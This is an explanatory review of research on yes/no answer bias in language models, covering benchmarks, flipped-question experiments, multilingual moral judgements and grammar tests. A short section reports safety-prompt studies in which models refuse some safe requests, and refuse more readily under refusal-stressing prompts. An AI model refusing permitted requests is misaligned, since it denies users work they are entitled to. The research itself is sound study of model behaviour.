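*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), an earlier and much broader study, also found that the effect of size depends on the measure. It tested ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with about 264,000 examples in all. The models were Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B and Falcon (7B and 40B), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. "Yes" and "no" were the most common labels, each appearing in about 75 tasks.

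The first measure, RSD, is the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on the different labels, divided by its overall accuracy. With zero or two examples in the prompt, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6. On a task with two equally common labels, a model with that RSD and an overall accuracy of 60% would be right on 96% of the items with one label and 24% of those with the other. Base models were worse, at around 0.9. Eight examples in the prompt lowered RSD to about 0.4, and more examples helped little.

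The second measure, BiasScore, is how far the average probability a model gives each label is from an even split. It reached 0.25 with no examples, which for two labels corresponds to an average of 75% on one and 25% on the other. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on RSD but often worse on BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz take this to mean that these models were more confident about some labels than others, even as their accuracy became more equal across labels. Neither measure records which label a model prefers, so the study shows that label bias was widespread and strong, but not whether models generally lean towards yes. The models tested are also old and, at 7B to 40B parameters, fairly small.

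### When models decide to act

In an October 2026 study, Dong and colleagues found a clear majority on one side. They wrote 1,880 questions about using a tool in a physical situation. Each question describes a state, such as a very dry room, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is wise.

The right answers come from a rule. The state is a whole number, the goal is zero, and each tool moves the state one to three steps up or down. The evidence score is the distance from zero before using the tool minus the distance after, and yes is right only when the score is above zero. For example, a very dry room is at −2. A humidifier that adds two steps brings it to 0, for a score of +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes it to −5, for a score of −3. Yes is the right answer to half of the questions. Most tools appear in one state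 where they help and another where they do harm, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a tool is for.

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

P(yes) = σ(a × (score − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a measures how strongly the answers depend on the evidence, and τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means that the model says yes less often than the rule warrants. (It behaves like the criterion c divided by d', so it isn't on the same scale as c.)

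The study ran 39 of its 44 open models with reasoning switched off, and the data were sufficient to estimate τ reliably for 21 of those. τ was positive for 18 of the 21; the exceptions were InternLM2.5 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Small 3.2. The median model answered yes to only 47% of the questions where the tool would help and to 15% of those where it would do harm.

The count of 18 out of 21 covers only models that could do the task to some extent, so it leaves out the most extreme ones. Twelve others had no usable τ, in many cases because their answers barely depended on the evidence, and some of these gave the same answer to nearly everything. Qwen 3 0.6B and InternLM2.5 1.8B almost always answered yes, while Nemotron Nano 9B almost always answered no. The count is therefore compatible with a strong yes bias in very small models, which Qwen 3 0.6B also shows in the probability inferences.

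Mistakes by the language models that annotated the tools' properties don't explain the reluctance, because the tested models looked more ready to act when Dong and colleagues added errors to the annotations on purpose. Dong and colleagues also tested 16 models with reversed questions. In four of them (the three from the Qwen 3.5 family and GLM-4 32B), the reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were reluctant to approve the action even after a correction for that preference.

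In several families, τ moves towards zero as the models grow. In Qwen 3 it falls from above +3 at 4B to +2.78 at 8B, +2.36 at 14B and +0.14 at 32B. In Gemma 3 it falls from +2.17 at 12B to +1.77 at 27B. Dong and colleagues warn that part of this decline comes from better discrimination, because τ shrinks when a model separates good uses from bad ones more clearly, even if it is just as reluctant.

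The yes-rates suggest that this is most of the explanation. On a balanced set, the yes-rate equals accuracy minus the share of negatives correctly rejected, plus one half. By this formula, Qwen 3 8B and 14B both say yes about a quarter of the time, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B about a third. The Qwen 3.5 models stay near 20% from 4B to 27B. Only Qwen 3 32B differs clearly from the smaller models in its family, at 50%, and it said yes only 39% of the time in another run with the same wording.

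Pooled over all families, τ has no relation to size. Two releases of Mistral Small have the same 24B parameters, but the January 2025 release has a τ of +2.18 and a yes-rate of about 33%, while the June 2025 release has a τ of −1.10 and a yes-rate of about 62%. Differences between versions of a model can evidently matter more than a large change in size.

### The same model on different tasks

Several models were tested on both benchmarks, and yes was the correct answer half the time in each, so their yes-rates can be compared.

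| Model | Yes-rate on probability inferences | Yes-rate on tool questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 30% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85% | 36% |

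The smallest Qwen models lean towards yes on both tests, and Qwen 3 4B leans towards no on both. Qwen 3 4B's lean on the second test makes it less likely that the restricted output caused its lean on the first. Qwen 3 8B, however, leans towards yes on one test and heavily towards no on the other.

DeepSeek-R1 32B changes even more between the two studies, but it also had to answer the probability questions directly, while it could reason before answering the tool questions. Direct answering may be a poor test of a model trained mainly to reason first.

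Dong and colleagues checked more systematically whether a model's reluctance carries over to other tasks. Across 18 models, τ had almost no correlation with the criterion c on two of four other tests of when to act (−0.01 and −0.02) and a weak one on a third (+0.19). The correlation on the fourth was +0.51, but it depended on three models. Discrimination carried over much better than reluctance, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the four tests.

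Tests on more practical material show the same instability. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) had models judge whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of the samples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 68.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. The paper's other figures imply that about 52% of the samples were vulnerable, so all four flagged too many. Opus leans towards no on the probability inferences, with a yes-rate of 38%. (The paper promotes its own specialised model, which did best in the comparison.)

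On a similar task, *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found that most models without task-specific training scored within a few points of 50% accuracy because of biases in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards "vulnerable" by 94.8 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini towards "safe" by 85.5. The task alone clearly does not determine the direction of the bias either.

Llama 3.1 8B is roughly balanced in the table above, but it leaned heavily toward "No" in a small language test. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked models to detect light-verb constructions, phrases like "take a walk" in which the verb adds little meaning. Llama found none of the 49 positive examples, so its true detection rate on this task is unlikely to be much above 6%. *RBCorr* (2026) used other sets of yes/no questions and reports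 a moderate preference for "No" in all the models it tested.

Both main benchmarks consist of short, artificial English sentences, and each covers a single kind of judgement. Social-media posts contain much more that could affect a model's answer, such as slang, sarcasm and offensive words, and the right label is often debatable. The benchmarks are good evidence that models' yes-rates differ greatly under the same conditions, but they can't show what a model's yes-rate would be on real posts.

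Most of the results also come from models that answered without reasoning. Dong and colleagues tested ten models with and without it. Reasoning significantly improved discrimination in the four models of 4B or smaller, but in none of the larger ones. It clearly reduced the bias toward answering no in four Qwen models; in Qwen 3.5 27B, for example, τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57. But τ barely changed in Granite 3.3 8B and rose slightly in Qwen 3 32B. Reasoning can thus change a classifier's yes-rate without making it better at telling positives from negatives.

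### When most of the right answers are yes

When yes is the most common correct answer on a test, a bias toward yes can raise a model's score without any added knowledge. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) includes 1,000 medical research questions that GPT-4 translated into Swedish, with people checking the translations. The models had to answer yes, no or maybe. The questions come from *PubMedQA* (2019), where experts labelled 55.2% of them yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. A program that always answers yes would therefore score about 55%.

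Of the 16 models scored on this part, only Llama 3.1 70B (56.8%) and Llama 3 70B (56.0%) did better than answering yes to every question would. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points, so neither score is distinguishable from that of a constant yes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 40.6% and GPT-4o scored 27.9%, both lower than answering no every time would score.

Moëll and colleagues found that many models favoured "yes" or "maybe" and that the yes bias raised their scores. Newer models tended to have a weaker yes bias and so scored lower. The question format probably made the bias worse. The original questions come with a study's abstract, but the Swedish ones average only eight words, too few to include one. Without the evidence, a model often has to rely mostly on its general knowledge and its preferred answer, and "maybe" is correct only 11% of the time. The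 researchers also marked answers in the wrong format as errors, so some lost points reflect formatting rather than a difference in bias.

They call this the least reliable part of their benchmark, and the scores show why. Llama 3.1 70B beats o3 by 16 points on the translated questions but trails it by 16 points on multiple-choice questions from the Swedish doctors' exam.

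## Experiments that vary wording, answer order and labels

A benchmark with known answers can show that a model is biased towards answering "no", but it can't easily show why. To find the cause, researchers ask about the same case in several ways, changing one thing at a time. Most of these experiments use moral questions, which have no agreed answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key.

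### The flipped question

Suppose a model reads about a doctor who breaks a rule to save more patients. It answers yes to "Do you approve?" and, in a new conversation, also answers yes to "Do you oppose?" These answers contradict each other, so neither can be taken as the model's judgment. A researcher who asked only one of the questions would record approval or opposition depending on which one they chose.

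Let y₁ be the share of yes answers to "Do you approve?" and y₂ the share of yes answers to "Do you oppose?", over many stories or repetitions. The pair then gives two measures, which are rearranged from those of Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*:

stance = y₁ − y₂

bias = y₁ + y₂ − 1

A model that approves in 70% of cases and opposes in the other 30% has a stance of +0.4 and a bias of 0. A model that always answers yes has a stance of 0 and a bias of +1. As in the benchmark on probability words, the average yes-rate is ½ (1 + bias).

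The test assumes that the two questions are true opposites. Someone who neither approves nor opposes can sincerely answer no to both, so a small negative bias doesn't prove a preference for the word "no". A bias of zero doesn't prove consistency either, because random answers also average zero.

### Three studies that found more negative answers

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people in experiments that Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than the people did.

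If every question asks whether to act, a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for the word "no". A second experiment, with 474 new participants, therefore reworded the dilemmas without changing the choice. The models still favoured inaction, but they also favoured "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People's answers stayed fairly stable. Everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum gave the same result. The preference for "no" may not have extended to every model, since an earlier abstract by Cheung, Maier and Lieder lists GPT-4o as an exception.

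In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun tested five models on classification tasks with known labels. The models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral prompt offered two options, "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

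In English, switching from the neutral prompt to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The table shows the shares for the 3,394 English items. The last column applies the flipped-question formula to the "agree" and "disagree" prompts.

| Model | Second option, neutral prompt | No, plain question | Yes to "agree?" | Yes to "disagree?" | Bias |
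|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. However, the last column shows that four of the five models said yes too often across the two opposite questions. Over all three languages, the same is true of 11 of the 15 model-language combinations.

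The conclusions differ because of the choice of baseline. Braun compares how often the model answered no to "Do you disagree?" with how often it picked the second option in the neutral prompt. But a no to that question stands for the first option. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option for 86% of items in the neutral prompt and answered no to "Do you disagree?" for only 41%, so the noes fell when measured against the first option.

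The models chose the first option less often in both wordings than in the neutral prompt. The neutral prompt always listed that option first, so a preference for the first-listed answer may have inflated its share. "Disagree" questions are also harder to parse, and some of the yes answers may be mistakes. The study is good evidence that a yes/no question can yield fewer positive labels than a choice between two named options, but weak evidence for a bias against the word "yes".

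Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values. The models rated 74.5% of the statements above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale, which counted as support. Support fell to 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. It was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped. Support was therefore lower than in the ratings even without the words "yes" and "no".

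The same models then judged 213 news headlines that eight people had rated.

| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| K or L, with the meanings swapped half the time | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The drop from 39.9% to 24.6% reflects a lean towards negative judgments, because the balanced letters rule out a preference for either label. The gap between the last two rows comes from the wording. The models answered yes to "positive?" for 23.2% of headlines and to "negative?" for 40.7%, which gives a bias of −0.36 and an average yes-rate of 32%. The models' ratings showed no significant overall bias relative to the human ratings, so the problem probably lay in the two-way answers. However, all five models are now old, and playing a respondent may change how a model judges a headline.

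Changing the labels can also change the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" expresses a view of the case, but it also uses the word "yes", picks the option that the prompt usually prints first, and affirms what the question proposed. Huang separated these four things in 1.35 million trials, run between June and August 2026 on ten models in 23 configurations that differed in how much the models could reason. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, and every trial was a new conversation.

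The first step measures the model's stance without a yes/no question. The model rates how acceptable a course of action is, for example from 0 to 10, and separately rates the alternative. The stance is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Twenty-four versions of the rating question vary the scale, its direction and the wording. The resulting stances typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21, so the ratings are a usable reference.

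The second step crosses the flipped question with the printed order. The model answers both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", once with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Each order gives its own bias, and the two combine as follows:

word = ½ (bias with yes first + bias with no first)

position = ½ (bias with yes first − bias with no first)

In the usual order, with "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 and answered yes about 5% of the time. With "no" first, the published components imply a bias of −0.49, or answering yes about a quarter of the time. Coherent answers would give a yes-rate of 50% in both orders. The word term is −0.70. The position term is −0.21, which means the model favoured whichever answer was printed last.

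The third step replaces the answer words with letters. The question still asks either whether the model approves or whether it opposes, but the model must answer A for yes and B for no, or the reverse. Combining the two verbs, two letter assignments and two printed orders gives eight versions. In half of them the affirmative answer is A, in half it comes first, and in half it favours the course of action. If the model still affirms more often than it denies, the letter, position and stance can't be the reason. Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment. It resembles acquiescence, one of the three meanings of positive bias, though no user in these prompts states an opinion to agree with.

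| Model, reasoning off | Bias, "yes or no" | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna behave in nearly opposite ways. Sonnet's strong lean towards "no" disappears when letters replace the words, but it then favours B, which it chose about 70% of the time. Sonnet's exact figures are uncertain because Huang could decode complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned yes/no trials, and the letter results cover 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

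Luna's yes/no answers look balanced, but when the answers were labelled with letters, it chose the affirmative one 71% of the time. It affirmed that it approved of courses of action in about 57% of trials and that it opposed the same ones in about 85%, based on the published components. The pattern also appeared with other labels, such as digits and plus and minus signs.

A balanced flip test misses this because the affirmative answer to a yes/no question is always the word "yes". Swapping the verb or the printed order never separates the two, so the word term is the sum of a preference about the word and a preference about affirming. For Luna, the sum is close to zero. The experiment does not show whether the model's preference for affirming is offset by an equally strong preference against the word "yes" or arises only when it answers with arbitrary labels.

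For someone who classifies with the literal words "yes" and "no", only the net bias matters, and Luna's was small. The bias hidden by the net figure matters when the format changes. Switching from words to letters to remove word bias would have raised Luna's affirmative answers from just under half to 71%.

Verdict attachment also depends on how the question is flipped. Huang repeated the experiment on three models, flipping the question by asking about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word term went from −0.70 to −0.85. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one pair of verbs and may not apply to the model in general. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini also had positive verdict attachments in the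 original experiment, +0.26 and +0.22, although their yes/no biases were only +0.07 and +0.01.

### Where the biases show, and what reduces them

The size of a bias depends on how close the cases are. Huang models the probability of choosing a course of action as:

P = σ((stance ± m) / s)

The sign is plus when the bias favours that course and minus when it opposes it. The offset m is the strength of the bias, and s measures how gradually the answers change with the stance. With m and s both at 0.3, a model with no preference chooses the course 73% of the time in one wording and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 points. When the model clearly favours the course, at a stance of +1, the figures are 99% and 91%, a gap of 8 points.

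A model can therefore look unbiased because the test was too easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both had little average word bias. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a bias should have shown. Gemini was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted curve gives it a sizeable offset towards "no". For content moderation, this would mean that results on obvious posts are a poor guide to results on borderline ones. On ten new dilemmas, the curve predicted Claude Haiku 4.5's average word bias well (−0.44, against an observed −0.49), but its predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20).

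Reasoning removed much of the most extreme bias. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's bias went from −0.91 to about −0.21, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to about −0.43. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the yes/no bias hardly changed, but verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort. Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it, as Sonnet 5 at low effort produced none on 99% of calls.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the statements. Two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the statements and never assigned opposite decisions. The results correlated closely with the ratings (median 0.87). Models that contradict themselves in yes/no form can evidently still give fairly consistent judgments of a case when answering in other formats.

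### Six languages and negative questions

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, October 2026) extended the comparison to eight models and six languages: English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models judged up to 105 short stories per language. Each question came in two opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?", and the model had to start its reply with yes or no.

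All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards no. The average bias was −0.11, which corresponds to a yes-rate of 39%. This study's measure is half the one used above, so the equivalent bias on that scale is −0.22. Averaged over languages, GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol leaned least, with yes-rates of about 45%, and Qwen3.8-27B leaned most, with about 31%. The strength of the lean also varied by language, in a pattern that differed between models.

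Some of these "no" answers may reflect the content of the stories rather than bias. The lean toward "no" was stronger for stories about acceptable behaviour than for stories about violations. An act can be harmless without being "right" in any meaningful sense, so "no" can be a reasonable answer to both questions. The study didn't test this explanation.

When the same models chose between two lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", they slightly favoured the statement containing the term used in the question (+0.08) and the statement that came second (+0.05). So a model can lean towards "no" when it answers in words and towards the question's term when it answers in letters. Swapping the order of the options corrects only the preference for the second option.

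A yes or no reply to a negative question can be ambiguous. Asked "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?", a person who disagrees might say "No, I don't" or "Yes, that's right, I don't". Languages differ in which reply is normal, and a single language can allow both. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to interpret the full sentence that followed each opening yes or no, and compared the results with a fixed rule that counts yes as affirming the term in the question.

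The rule and the sentence disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Stronger judge models re-read a sample of these disagreements. Their readings matched the sentence in 93% to 96% of the cases from negative questions, but in only about half of those from plain questions. The 3.3% figure is therefore partly due to the judge's errors, while the disagreements after negative questions are mostly real.

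Small changes in phrasing can change what "yes" means. In English, the fixed rule for interpreting an opening yes or no matched the sentence it began in 99% of replies to questions like "Don't you think it was wrong?" but in only 22% of replies to questions like "Do you not agree?" For questions of the form "Wasn't it wrong?", the rule matched 97% of the time in English but only 21% in Chinese. The models' judgments hardly changed. Across stories, the sentences after negative questions correlated at 0.94 with sentences the models wrote freely, whereas the opening words correlated at only 0.67 with the sentences they began. A classifier that stores only the first word of such a reply will therefore reverse many labels, and changing the cut-off can't correct them.

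### Instructions around the question

Developers often put general instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, from November 2026, tested how these instructions affect refusals. Thirteen models received the same safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Refusal counts as the positive response here, so a lower criterion c means that a model refuses more readily.

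The type of prompt explained much more of the variation in c than in d' (effect sizes of 0.286 and 0.080, where 1 would mean it explained all the variation left over by the other factors). All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Adding detail to the prompt lowered c from 0.51 (vague) to 0.44 (explicit) and 0.36 (explicit, with instructions for doubtful cases). Average d' did not differ significantly between these three levels of detail (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

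Under the bell-curve formulas, going from the vague to the most detailed prompts raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe requests from 4.6% to 5.8%. Both rates rise, as they would if the model's cut-off for refusing had moved. A more detailed definition in a classification prompt might have the same effect, but refusing a request is different from labelling a text, and a definition can add information that a general safety instruction lacks.

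The measurements are also rough. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, and Llama 3.1 8B first sorted the responses into refusals and other types. In a check of 105 responses from those three models, the final labels matched a human rater's 69% of the time. Most disagreements involved replies that offered safe help, which the analysis counts as non-refusals.

### From moral questions to classification

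Without correct answers, a moral experiment can't measure true or false positive rates. It can show that a model gives contradictory answers, but not which answer is wrong or whether a bias towards no would make a classifier better or worse. On labelled data, the effect of that bias depends on the model's existing errors. In Braun's legal tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had only nine false positives on non-compete clauses with the neutral prompt, so a shift towards no could do little except lower its accuracy. Mistral Small had 40 false positives on a confidentiality task, and the same shift helped.

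The direction of the bias doesn't reliably carry over from one task to another. All 48 combinations in the six-language study leaned towards no, but the models in the probability benchmark were almost evenly split between leaning yes and leaning no. The size of the bias may also vary by task. Moral dilemmas are hard by design, and word and position biases have the most effect when the model is undecided. The same model should give contradictory answers less often on posts that are mostly easy to classify, unless the bias is strong enough to override clear evidence.

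The sensitivity to format does seem to carry over. Models judged 23% of the headlines positive when the question asked about "positive" and 59% when it asked about "negative", even though the headlines had human ratings. Some models also preferred the word "no" on the tool-use questions, which had correct answers. Moderation categories, like "right" and "wrong", can leave a gap between them. A rude post may be neither hateful nor harmless, so answering no to both questions is not necessarily an error.

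If a classifier's prompt is fixed and hand-labelled examples are available, the false-positive and false-negative rates measured on them already include the effects of all these biases. The crossed experiments are useful when someone wants to change the prompt. Reversing the answer words would help with a model like Sonnet 4.5, whose bias comes mostly from the answer word, but would do little for a model that applies too strict a standard. Without labelled examples, asking the question both ways at least shows where the model contradicts itself, so a person can review those items first.

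## Comparisons of a model's answers with its probabilities, attention and knowledge

Researchers compare a model's yes/no answers with other evidence from the same model, such as the probabilities it gives to whole sentences or its answers to open questions, to find out whether it had the information to answer correctly. Rewording a question can show that a model contradicts itself, but not whether it had that information.

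### A dispute over grammar

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), all OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, with five correct and five incorrect sentences for each of eight points of grammar, such as the order of adjectives. They presented each sentence ten times, giving 800 answers per model.

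Half the sentences were correct, so the published yes-rates and accuracies determine the other figures in the table.

| Model | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Correct sentences accepted | Incorrect sentences accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

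The three models were about equally poor at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, but they differed greatly in how often they answered yes. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten for each point of grammar. They did about as well as the models on correct sentences and far better on incorrect ones.

The models also answered inconsistently, with about two of the ten answers to each sentence differing from the majority on average. Taking the majority answer for each sentence raised the overall yes-rate from 75% to 85%, so majority voting can strengthen a bias.

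Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, such as "I eated an apple" for "I ate an apple", and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. (A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.) The correct sentence was more probable in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight points of grammar. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "The cake that the boy who the dog had chased dropped was ruined". People judged only 47% of those sentences correctly.

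The people in Hu and colleagues' study had pressed C for correct or N for incorrect, while the models had answered freely. When the models got the C/N instruction, the bias towards yes disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2. Both stayed near chance, so the new format changed davinci3's cut-off without improving its judgements. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people. Huang found a similar effect of format in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose lean towards "no" disappeared when letters replaced the words.

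Some of the yes answers counted as wrong were also debatable. Dentella and colleagues classed sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as incorrect, but 43% of their participants accepted them.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matching one to compare it with, so models should have to do the same. The sentence-probability cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect sentences classified only 60% of them correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the models' own answers. In a longer article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) found 55% to 61% for 13 other models. They also disputed some of the scoring by Hu's team, which had, for example, counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C"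 as a C. They suggested that GPT-4 might have seen the test sentences online, but accepted that the newer models did better.

A later paper explains why probabilities work for pairs and fail for single sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from the idea that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar:

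log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(incorrect sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + constant

Here ε is the small probability of a grammatical slip. Both sentences in a matched pair have the same message, so the message's probability cancels and only the effect of the slip remains. Between unrelated sentences, differences in the message's probability can easily outweigh that effect. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the incorrect "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons.

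Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B on large sets of English sentences. The models gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in about 80% of matched pairs, but when sentences were scored individually, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

One side therefore measured the model's answers, and the other measured the probabilities it assigned to sentences. Users receive the answers, and davinci3 would have been useless to them as a grammar checker because it accepted 84% of the incorrect sentences. Its probabilities show that it contained information about grammar that its answers did not reflect. But users couldn't classify a sentence with those probabilities either, because the test compares two matched sentences and a user has only the one that needs checking.

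Neither side reported how probable "Yes" was relative to "No" after each question. Those scores would have shown whether the models ranked the sentences well despite a badly placed cut-off between "Yes" and "No". *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had already distinguished asking a model about language from reading its probabilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that questions hide more of what small models can do than of what larger ones can. If so, a small model that answers yes to nearly everything may still contain useful information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) concludes that models' answers about grammar do not reflect their own sentence probabilities.

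*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on 24,000 logic questions, half of which had yes as the right answer. Its ten open models leaned towards yes on plain statements, as Dentella and colleagues would have expected, but towards no on statements about what must be true. People did not lean towards no on the "must" statements. So even among older models, the yes bias did not hold for every kind of statement. The 2026 results of *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* show that newer models also have strong biases.

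### Attention to the word "No"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, studied models that say no too often. They turned questions about general knowledge, mathematics and logic into yes/no questions, such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" For questions whose correct response was no, GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer. Most of the models had much lower recall than precision, so they wrongly said no more often than they wrongly said yes. Mistral 7B said yes to only 16% of the correct answers to school maths problems.

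The instruction told the model to answer "Yes or No", so both words were in the prompt. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which determine how much the state at one position draws on each earlier position. Yu and colleagues suspected that some heads draw more on the word "No" than on "Yes", whatever the question. For each head they computed a negative attention score:

NAS = Σ (a_yes + a_no) × log(a_no / a_yes)

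The weights a_yes and a_no measure how strongly the head attends to each word, and the sum runs over the positions after the instruction. A position with a weight of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" adds about 0.44. Equal weights add nothing, and a larger weight on "Yes" makes the term negative. Adding up the scores of all the heads gives a score for the whole model.

Across 1,500 prompts, the score rose with the model's confidence in "no", with correlations from 0.36 to 0.63. Of the 100 highest-scoring heads in each model, 74% to 80% were the same across general knowledge, mathematics and logic tasks.

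Yu and colleagues then retrained the highest-scoring heads one at a time, changing only the parameters that set their attention. They used questions that the model had wrongly answered with "No" but could answer correctly in open form. The target was always "Yes", and they stopped training early to avoid creating a yes bias.

The table shows results before and after retraining. The last three columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

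| Model and task | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 72% → 76% | 56% → 68% | 9% → 16% | 1.47 → 1.49 | +0.60 → +0.27 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 65% → 71% | 42% → 59% | 7% → 15% | 1.23 → 1.29 | +0.83 → +0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 54% → 55% | 34% → 84% | 24% → 74% | 0.30 → 0.34 | +0.57 → −0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | 50% → 51% | 16% → 78% | 15% → 75% | 0.05 → 0.09 | +1.01 → −0.73 |

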